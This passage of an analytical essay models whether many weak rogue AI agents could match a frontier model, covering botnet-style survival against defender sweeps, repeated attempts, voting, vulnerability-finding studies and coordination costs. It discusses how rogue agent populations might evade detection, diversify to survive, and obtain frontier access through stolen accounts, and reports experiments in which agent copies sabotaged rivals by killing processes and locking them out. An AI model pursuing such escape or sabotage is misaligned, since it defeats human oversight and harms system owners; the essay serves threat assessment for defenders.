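The chance that at least one copy survives can't exceed 1 − c, however large n is. If c is 0.9, that chance is at most 10%, whether there are a million copies or a billion.

Adding different kinds of agent protects a botnet in a way that adding identical copies does not. If a botnet has m kinds, each with its own signature, and defenders find each signature independently with probability c, at least one kind survives with probability 1 − c^m. At c = 0.9, the probability is 65% with ten kinds and 96% with thirty. These figures hold even if each kind has thousands of copies.

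Real botnets have mostly been easy to recognise. A quirk in Mirai's code marked every message it sent in search of new devices. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 116 billion messages with this mark in their records, where they expected about 86 by chance. Defenders could identify machines infected with Conficker because each day those machines contacted addresses the defenders had taken over.

Copies can also differ in one respect but be identical in another. Emotet changed its code each time it ran, which made it hard for antivirus programs to recognise, but every copy took orders from the same servers, so the police only had to seize those. Sality, a botnet that dates from 2003, had no central servers because its machines passed instructions to one another. *Après plus de 20 ans d’activité, l’un des plus vieux botnets* (Claessens, 2026) reported in September that the security company CrowdStrike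 and the authorities had used that shared network against it. So kinds have to be counted separately for each feature the defenders could use, and the smallest count sets the limit.

For six years, defenders could see nearly all the machines infected with Conficker, but each owner decided separately whether to clean up. As a result, c was low, because it depends on removing copies as well as finding them.

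### Where AI agents differ from bots

Unlike a bot, which follows a program, an AI agent can respond to the machine it is on. One agent might notice a search under way and move, while another might rewrite its tools so that they no longer match a published signature. This would increase the number of kinds in the population without anyone designing them. The copies would still share a model, whose parameters are a very large file that is the same wherever it is stored. Because they start with the same knowledge, they may well also choose the same hiding places.

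Criminals have begun to combine botnets with AI models. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet whose program uses xAI's model Grok to choose from a list of preset actions that help it stay on a computer. Grok doesn't invent new actions, so the bots are still far from being full AI agents. Relying on a hosted model also gives defenders a new central point to attack, because the company running it can refuse the botnet's requests.

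Running the model on the hijacked devices would avoid that, but a camera or a router can't hold it. In the experiments described earlier, even the small version of Qwen3.5 occupied a whole H100 chip, with up to eight agents sharing a server. At that rate, 60,000 agents need 7,500 H100s, or 60,000 with the large version. The three million devices in the botnets of March 2026 could not together replace those chips, since almost none could run a single copy. The owner of eight H100s, which can draw more than five kilowatts, is also likely to notice that someone else is using them, while the owner of a webcam may never notice that it is sending junk traffic.

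The agents are also easier to remove because they need such hardware, and each chip has an owner who pays for it and can switch it off. Suppose 60,000 agents run on chips rented from 20 cloud companies, and each company, once alerted, has a 99% chance of shutting down every rogue agent on its chips. In the survival formula, n is then 20, not 60,000, and the chance that at least one agent survives is 18%. If the agents were spread over 3,000 small owners who responded just as reliably, that chance would be almost 100%. Those owners would probably respond less reliably, as the owners of computers infected with Conficker did.

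A rogue population would gain little from having tens of thousands of agents when flooding a target with traffic. If 60,000 agents each had their own connection of 100 megabits per second, together they could send 6 terabits per second, about a fifth of the record flood. A single agent controlling a botnet like Aisuru could send far more, as its human operators did.

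## Many weak attempts against one strong attempt

On a task that an agent either completes or doesn't, such as finding a software flaw, extra copies help only if one of them succeeds and someone can tell which one. Failed attempts don't add up the way junk traffic from a million cameras does. Suppose that many copies of a weak agent each try the same task without sharing what they learn, while a strong agent tries it once.

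### Repeated attempts with a checker

A checker is a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A password opens an account or it doesn't, and a program crashes or keeps running. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds has the same form as a botnet's chance of surviving a sweep:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, a 95% chance again takes about 3/p attempts.

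| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance that 60,000 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 6% |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0% |

A weak agent that succeeds with probability p needs log(1 − P) / log(1 − p) independent attempts to match one attempt by a strong agent that succeeds with probability P. If the strong agent succeeds 60% of the time and the weak one 20%, the weak agent needs about four attempts.

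A model's average success rate can include tasks it never solves. A model that solves 1% of a set of tasks may have a 1% chance on each of them, in which case 300 attempts at any one task will probably solve it. But it may instead solve the same 1% of tasks every time and always fail the rest, in which case repeated attempts gain nothing.

Many checkers also make mistakes. Aksu (2026) showed in *Odds Law* that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a weak agent is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Passing the check raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, so slightly more than half of the accepted answers are still wrong. If the agent is right only once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99% of the accepted answers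 are wrong. Weaker agents therefore need a better checker as well as more attempts. In the 1% example, a second, equally accurate check whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise the share of right answers to about 99%.

### Tasks with many steps

If an agent must get every step of a task right, its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose a weak agent succeeds at each step half the time and a strong one 95% of the time.

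| Steps | Weak agent finishes | Strong agent finishes | Weak attempts to match one strong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 77% | 47 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | about 930 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 36% | about 465,000 |

The strong agent is less than twice as likely as the weak one to succeed at any single step, but about 376,000 times as likely to finish all 20 steps.

Most of this advantage disappears if the agents can check each step and retry it. The weak agent then needs two tries per step on average, or 40 for the whole task, and with 100 tries it is almost certain to finish. If the weak side instead runs five copies at once on every step and moves on when any of them succeeds, the same 100 tries finish the task 53% of the time, which still beats the strong agent's single attempt. The strong agent can retry too, but it needs about 21 tries on average, so its advantage shrinks from a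 factor of 465,000 to a factor of about two.

In a conflict, a failed step may also alert the other side. Suppose each failure has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the agent and ending the attempt, and that otherwise the agent can retry. Over 20 steps, the weak agent then finishes 15% of the time and the strong one 90%, so it takes about 14 weak attempts to match the success rate of one strong attempt. An agent that is hiding, unlike one that is programming, often has no way to check its work, because it may not learn that it made a mistake until the defenders shut it down.

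Experiments with teams of AI agents fit this arithmetic fairly well. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five agents handle the requirements, design, scheduling, coding and testing of software projects. They tried ten models and ran each team ten times. Teams with the weaker models completed none of the project, though those just below the threshold still wrote a lot of code. When the researchers put a weaker model into several roles of a strong team, the losses from each replacement roughly multiplied. The models were old ones from the Qwen and Spark families, so newer models would probably finish the same project, and the threshold would then lie at harder projects.

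### Voting without a checker

If nobody can check the answers, the weak side can let its copies vote. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when this works. If each voter is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and voters err independently, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

When each voter is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right 25% of the time and a majority vote of 101 only 2%. Voting among copies of a weak model can therefore give reliable answers to somewhat hard questions that the model usually gets right, but not to those it usually gets wrong, where a frontier model matters most.

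Voting tolerates lower accuracy on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer only needs more votes than any other. If a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers scatter widely, the right answer wins. But wrong answers often cluster. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average.

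The Colombian test also shows how much a checker matters. The best single model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice tests. Even so, with a reliable way to recognise the right answer, the group would have beaten its best member.

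### How correlated errors shrink a group

Condorcet's result assumes that voters err independently, and copies of a model don't. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two voters. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. For N voters who are each right with probability p, the share of right votes varies from question to question, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance as

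p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With independent voters, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters whose votes would vary as much as those of the group:

effective N = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, eight voters count as 2.6 and 60,000 count as 3.3.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, tried to vary the copies' reasoning by assigning different strategies to different attempts, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The approach failed, and the underlying model's ability mattered far more.

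Running the same model several times changed little in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to stand in for individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs were not measurably better than one for the groups that the models represented worst.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is correct. Taking the majority of three runs of the same model barely reduced losses from wrong decisions. Models from different families did better, but their underlying judgements still had a correlation of about 0.6. This measure is higher than the correlation between their errors, so it shouldn't be used in the 1/ρ formula.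 In the simplest version of Li and Hai's model, if voters are right 80% of the time and have that correlation, a majority vote of infinitely many would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured error correlation among models that judge which of two answers is better. Five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt, made ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

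These figures might suggest that the weaker judges make the better panel, but the results of the votes tell a different story. Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. On 400 pairs of answers, they found:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models | 92% | 93.3% |
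| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 91.5% |

Voting raised the small models by a few points but left them more than 20 points behind a single frontier model. On another set of 300 pairs, about safety, the frontier models averaged only 71%, and a vote of the five open-weight models reached 69%. So voting may close a small gap but seems unlikely to close a large one. Sharp and colleagues also expect the returns from extra agents to diminish steeply when the agents are very similar.

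Hossain and colleagues found that frontier and open-weight models share few mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.07. Defenders who have the frontier model may therefore catch errors that more frontier copies would miss by adding a few open-weight models. The rogue side can't combine the two kinds of model unless it gets access to a frontier model.

### Separate games and pooled games

When an agent has an opponent, its chance of success depends on the gap in skill between them. Chess players measure this gap with Elo ratings. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score, per game,

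1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker player expects one point in 101 games. If 100 copies of that player each play a separate game, and draws are impossible, they have a 63% chance of winning at least one. A 95% chance takes about 300 games, and every further 400 points of rating gap multiplies that number by about ten.

Draws lower the weaker side's chances of winning a game, because much of its expected score can come from half-points. Identical copies may also all lose in the same way, so they need to vary their play. The formula also assumes that the stronger player is at full strength in every game. A human playing 100 opponents at once can't manage that, but a side with a frontier model can run 100 copies of it if it has enough chips.

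A 63% chance of at least one win in 100 attempts is useful to an attacker who only needs to break into one organisation out of a hundred, but it doesn't help a side that has to win most of its games, since that side would still lose about 99 of the 100.

Pooling many players into one game gains much less than having them play separate games. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who had a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. If the 50,000 had instead played separate games, and each had been rated 1,000 Elo points below Kasparov, their expected total score would have been about 160 game points.

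The crowd did play much better than its average member, and Kasparov later said he had never worked harder on a game. But its members did not vote independently. They discussed moves on a public forum, four young experts suggested candidates, and the majority usually followed one of those experts, the American teenager Irina Krush. The crowd's strength came largely from finding good analysis and agreeing to follow it.

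Obata, Sugiyama, Hoki and Ito (2010), in *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi*, tested voting in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They made copies of a program differ slightly by adding random numbers to the way they scored positions, and a group of copies that voted on each move was stronger than one copy alone. In the same year Akara 2010, which took a vote among four different shogi programs, beat the leading women's professional Ichiyo Shimizu. Voting therefore adds some strength, but beating a single copy more often than not takes far less strength than beating an opponent rated 800 points higher, who would win about 100 games in 101 against that copy.

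Extra computation helps more when a program can use it to search for a better move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained agents to play the board game Hex and found that about fifteen times as much compute during play could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Jones compared the results to a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with 100 times as many draws as its opponent wins 100 times out of 101, which is equivalent to an 800-point Elo advantage.

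The toy contest works because anyone can see which number is highest. A search program comes close because it scores every move it considers on a single scale. Fifty thousand voters have no such scale, and neither do copies of an agent that can't judge one another's ideas. The extra search in Hex also went into one player's thinking, so it counts as more effort per agent rather than more agents.

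### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

Repeated attempts work unusually well for finding software flaws, because many flaws crash the program and a crash is easy to check. Some of the best evidence on cheap models also comes from this task. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it released only to selected partners, and said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws.

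Mythos also relied on many attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, ran many copies in parallel and pointed each at a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same flaw. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, as well as a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. A tool that detects memory errors checked the findings and worked very well. All 112 flaws that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 reported in the Firefox browser were real.

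Several researchers then tested whether smaller models could find the same flaws. Their results depended heavily on how much of the search they had done for the model.

Fort, who works at AISLE, a company with its own system for finding flaws, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a thousand adequate models searching everywhere would find more flaws than one brilliant model. Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, only the function that contained a flaw and an explanation of its context. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another declared the code safe.

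After a reader objected, Fort also showed the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Three of the six models that completed all the runs still reported a flaw every time, and only one was right every time. When a model reports a flaw whether or not there is one, its report is not evidence of a flaw, so the score of eight out of eight is less impressive. Fort calls these results an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search. In the LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critic objected to the hints, and Fort replied that AISLE's record on real software was separate from these small experiments.

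Models did much worse with less help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep ran three frontier models and two others eight times each on the same two flaws. When given the whole file, no model produced a fully correct finding. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 missed the right function all eight times, while Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned it every time but made it the main finding only once. When given just the faulty function, most models did far better.

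David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six of the Mythos flaws, handed over the right file and allowed three attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1, and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from 2025.)

GPT-5.5's successes all came on two of the six flaws, which it found in three of three and two of three attempts. If its average success rate of 28% had applied to every flaw, three attempts at each would have found between three and four of the six. The average therefore overstates how many flaws repeated attempts would find. Kimi K2's failures are harder to interpret, because 18 misses in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 15%. David and Gervais ran three Kimi attempts per flaw, but the money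 they spent on GPT-5.5 would have bought about 50.

Other tests did make use of the low price. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that shows a cheap model one file at a time and then asks it to review its own findings. Using GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, the scanner covered all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core in ten hours. Hundreds of candidate flaws survived the review. Fort's team examined the best 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100. When the scanner gave them the right file, several open-weight models also caught the Mythos FreeBSD flaw in one to three runs out of three.

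In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran this scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the Mythos flaw. Both models missed the flaw. When clearbluejar repeated the stage that had failed, one model caught it in 17 of 17 tries and the other in 11 of 14. Repetition helped, but clearbluejar already knew which file and stage to repeat.

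False alarms were a bigger problem. One of the two models reported 30 flaws, but clearbluejar checked them by hand and found only one was real. Having the same model check whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 to 5, and in a separate test this extra stage kept the Mythos flaw. A crash test would sort out the rest, but someone would have to build one for each candidate.

Some models can't do the work. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos describes giving several models the same step-by-step procedure. A smaller model derived from Qwen couldn't follow it. The open-weight GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, but used nearly three times as much text per search as the Claude models. Provos also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, but he used Claude models, steered them manually at times, and had the advantage of having added the faulty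 code to OpenBSD himself in 1998.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) describes the most recent and most demanding test. Seven models searched 12 components of the Windows core for flaws, without source code or hints about where the flaws were. Each model could produce up to 3 million tokens (pieces of text) per component. An automated judge replayed every crash on fresh machines and removed duplicates.

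| Model | Flaws in the first 2 million tokens | Flaws in the last million | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 17 | 2 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 7 | 8 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 8 | 5 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $23 |

Weaker models were not always cheaper. Each flaw GLM found cost ten times as much as one found by GPT-6 Sol. Only DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna found flaws more cheaply than GPT-6 Sol, and Luna found just four. DeepSeek found 19 flaws to Grok's 25, but a larger share of them were serious. At the usual bug bounty rates, DeepSeek's flaws were worth more than Grok's, and finding them cost a twentieth as much.

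For the price of GPT-6 Sol's search, an attacker could run DeepSeek's about 20 times. If every run found different flaws, the total would be some 380, more than three times GPT-6 Sol's 116. If every run found the same ones, it would stay near 19. Kim and colleagues repeated the search only with GPT-6 Sol, so it is unknown where in this range DeepSeek's total would fall. DeepSeek found new flaws more slowly as its search went on, which suggests the total would be closer to 19, though a fresh start might lead it to other parts of the program.

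The weaker models mainly struggled to recognise flaws in code they had opened. GLM opened 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a flaw, but it reported flaws in only 13. It ran nearly as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol but caused 76 crashes, compared with GPT-6 Sol's 431. More copies of GLM would mostly have read the same code again. That would have helped only if GLM had at least a small chance of recognising the flaws it missed, and one search per component isn't enough to tell whether it did.

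The frontier model, GPT-6 Sol, also missed at least three flaws within its budget that weaker models found. DeepSeek found one more flaw than GPT-6 Sol in each of two components, and GLM found one more in a third. Defenders who repaired everything GPT-6 Sol reported would still have left those three flaws open to an attacker with an open-weight model.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because companies had also begun to spend much more on the search. Epoch AI notes that finding flaws often suits many searchers working in parallel.

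Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. If the two models made similar numbers of attempts, matching one run of Mythos would have taken about 90 runs of Opus. The estimates of worldwide chip capacity suggest that the chips for one frontier agent could run only about twelve weaker ones. The results could be checked, since an exploit either works or doesn't, but the weaker side would still have needed seven or eight times as much compute as the stronger side.

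## What copies gain and lose by working together

Copies that work alone often repeat one another's efforts, and each has to start from scratch. If they can exchange messages, they can divide the work, build on one another's results and check one another's conclusions. But messages use compute, and one copy's mistake can mislead the rest. Whether working together helps depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, because stronger models tend to be better at it.

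### What coordination can add

Suppose 1,000 copies each pick one of 1,000 files at random to search for flaws. Some files get several copies, and about 370 get none. If the copies divided the files among themselves, they would cover all 1,000, about 1.6 times as many.

Copies of one model may be much worse at dividing up work than random choice would be, because they tend to choose alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a shared project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their part of it the same name. In another, researchers asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. Copies therefore need a division of labour more than people do. An operator can sometimes provide one without any conversation between the copies, by giving each a different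 file.

Sharing findings can help far more. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, where any failure ends the attempt, only about one weak agent in a million finishes alone. If each agent can record its progress so that the next one continues from there, finishing the task takes 21 weak agents on average. The strong agent needs about three attempts without sharing and two with it. Sharing therefore shrinks the strong agent's advantage from a factor of about 376,000 to about ten.

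Agents can build on each other's work only if each one can use what the last one left behind. A stolen password or a working piece of code is easy to pass on, but a partial understanding of a complicated system may not be. The next agent also has to trust that the recorded steps are right.

Copies can also check one another, although they tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a separate agent that only tests finished work does well in many fields, because it doesn't need to know how the work was done. The most serious failure is when the checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success.

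### What coordination costs

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 60,000 agents form about 1.8 billion, so the agents in a large population can't all talk to each other. They need a shared message board or a hierarchy, and their performance then depends heavily on the board or on the few agents at the top.

Each agent needs its own copy of the background to the task and has to summarise its results for the others. In Anthropic's tests, groups of agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. When one agent planned a program and others wrote, tested and reviewed it, they used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Some developers spent months building elaborate groups of agents, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked as well.

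This overhead could cancel much of the weaker side's advantage in numbers. About twelve weak agents fit on the chips that run one frontier agent. If working together multiplies the tokens they need by three to ten, the twelve do only as much work as one to four would without the overhead.

As a group grows, the number of tokens used per agent can fall before it rises. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. In larger groups, the extra coordination outweighed the savings.

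Copies can also interfere with one another without communicating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to run jobs on a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

### Which tasks suit a team

The broadest comparison of teams and single agents comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

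- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined together
- a centralised team, in which a lead agent gave out work and checked the results
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debated as equals
- a hybrid team, with a lead agent and some direct discussion between the others

Most teams had three working agents. Each team got the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent, so the experiment tested whether a fixed amount of compute does more in one agent or split among several. One model was unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, team and task set.

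| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

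Working together made almost no difference on average across all the tasks and teams (−0.3%). The gains came mainly from financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In the Minecraft tasks, agents had to craft an item in steps that each depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The teams split this work into unnecessary jobs and used up their budget on messages.

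Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teamwork should help weaker models more, since they fall below that level on more tasks. The threshold is uncertain, however, because the 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). Adding agents also helped slightly on the office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded at 63% of them.

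In financial analysis, teamwork did help the weaker models catch up. Google's models averaged 28% as single agents and 74% in centralised teams, while OpenAI's averaged 46.5% and 79%. Google's teams therefore easily beat OpenAI's single agents on the same budget. When both worked in teams, OpenAI's models still led, but by 5 points instead of about 18.

In the study, independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent that checked the work. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and a single agent failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The lower figure for teams with a lead agent still suggests that someone should check results before a group relies on them.

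Larger teams would need much more discussion. A curve fitted to the results predicts that ten agents would take about 157 turns to do what one agent does in seven. Because the experiments stopped at nine agents, the curve is weak evidence about thousands, which would probably split into small teams that rarely talk to one another.

### Searching for software flaws together

Anthropic tested coordination on a task that suits many agents, finding flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and a virtual machine each. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned to a part of the code.

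With the model Mythos Preview, the communicating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. This comparison favours the group because about half of its flaws were outside the core code assigned to the independent agents. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws per token.

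The group's freedom to choose where to search may therefore have mattered more than its conversations. Its agents looked wherever they thought flaws would be easiest to find, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so an attacker or defender with enough compute would benefit from using both methods. Anthropic expects specialisation and coordination to beat uncoordinated searching in the future.

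The model made a larger difference than the method. A group running the weaker Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview group. If the two groups used similar numbers of tokens, matching the Mythos Preview group would take at least six or seven Opus groups, and more if they found some of the same flaws.

### Weaker models also coordinate worse

Agents that search for flaws hardly depend on one another, because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil the others' work. To test closer cooperation, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, whether or not the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive.

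The models still differed in how they worked. For the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of contributions that reached the finished program fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, completed most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files.

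Another experiment tested whether agents share what they know. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option, while the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it used.

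Spreading the information over four agents turned an easy decision into one the weaker models usually got wrong. An attack on a large organisation involves similar problems, because one agent may find a password while another finds the system it opens, and weak agents may fail to connect the two.

These are all Claude models, and open-weight models may behave differently. Sonnet 5's results show that the ability to coordinate doesn't simply follow general ability. Coordination may also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models to coordinate instead of assigning roles through carefully written instructions. Open-weight models would presumably gain the same skill some months later.

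### When copies have conflicting goals

Copies of the same model do not automatically cooperate. In the Anthropic experiment with incompatible tasks, three copies each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They shut down rivals' processes, locked rivals out of the machine and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in some of these the agents held a contest between the languages and the losers gave way. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

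More capable models were not always more peaceful. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and their ability let them use force sooner.

A rogue population could split in this way if its copies had different instructions or had spent months in different places. Botnets built from Mirai's code attacked one another's servers, although they ran nearly the same program. Defenders could then fight the groups one at a time, which under the square law weakens the population even before the groups fight each other. Defenders face the same risk when their agents work for different companies, but they can ask a person to settle the dispute, as some agents in the experiment did.

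### A strong leader with cheap workers

Many weak agents can also work with a few strong ones. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's description of its Claude Research system. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 splits a question among agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, which search at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found the answers, while the single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, failed.

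The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and, by Epoch AI's calculation, 3.75 times as many as a single agent. Performance improved by a factor of 1.9, so each token achieved about half as much, although the cheaper model's tokens cost less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Yet upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

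The comparison leaves out two teams that would help explain the result, one made only of Opus agents and one made only of Sonnet agents. It therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the strong leader. Kim and colleagues ran a test that comes closer, with centralised teams on web research questions:

| Models | All strong | Strong leader, weak workers | Weak leader, strong workers |
|---|---|---|---|
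| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

Replacing the workers with a weaker model cut the team's accuracy by about half, even with a strong leader. The workers seem to have mattered slightly more than the leader, though the differences between the last two columns are small for a test of 100 questions. (The paper gives two different baselines for teams of Claude models, so the comparison is unclear.) Teams that debated as equals lost much less accuracy. One GPT-5 agent with two GPT-5 nano agents scored 51%, about the same as the 50% for three GPT-5 agents.

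The side with the frontier model can choose among all these teams. Suppose it has enough chips to run 3,000 frontier agents, and the weaker side uses the same number of chips to run 36,000 weak ones. The stronger side could instead run 1,500 frontier agents with twelve weak helpers each, for 19,500 agents in all. The weaker side would then outnumber it by less than two to one instead of twelve to one, and would have no frontier agents to lead its weak ones.

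Large numbers are a poor way to offset a capability edge wherever cheap helpers do the job well, because the stronger side can use them too, alongside a model the weaker side can't copy. The stronger side may choose not to, though, if it doesn't want to trust its defence to models that make more mistakes.

The weaker side might get limited access to a frontier model, for example through stolen accounts. This could be valuable if one strong agent can improve the performance of a group of weak ones, as it seemed to in the debates. A leader that mostly plans would also send far fewer requests than its workers, which may make the misuse harder for the company running the model to notice. But once the company notices, it can cut off access, and the group would lose all its leaders at once.

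### The intrusion at Hugging Face

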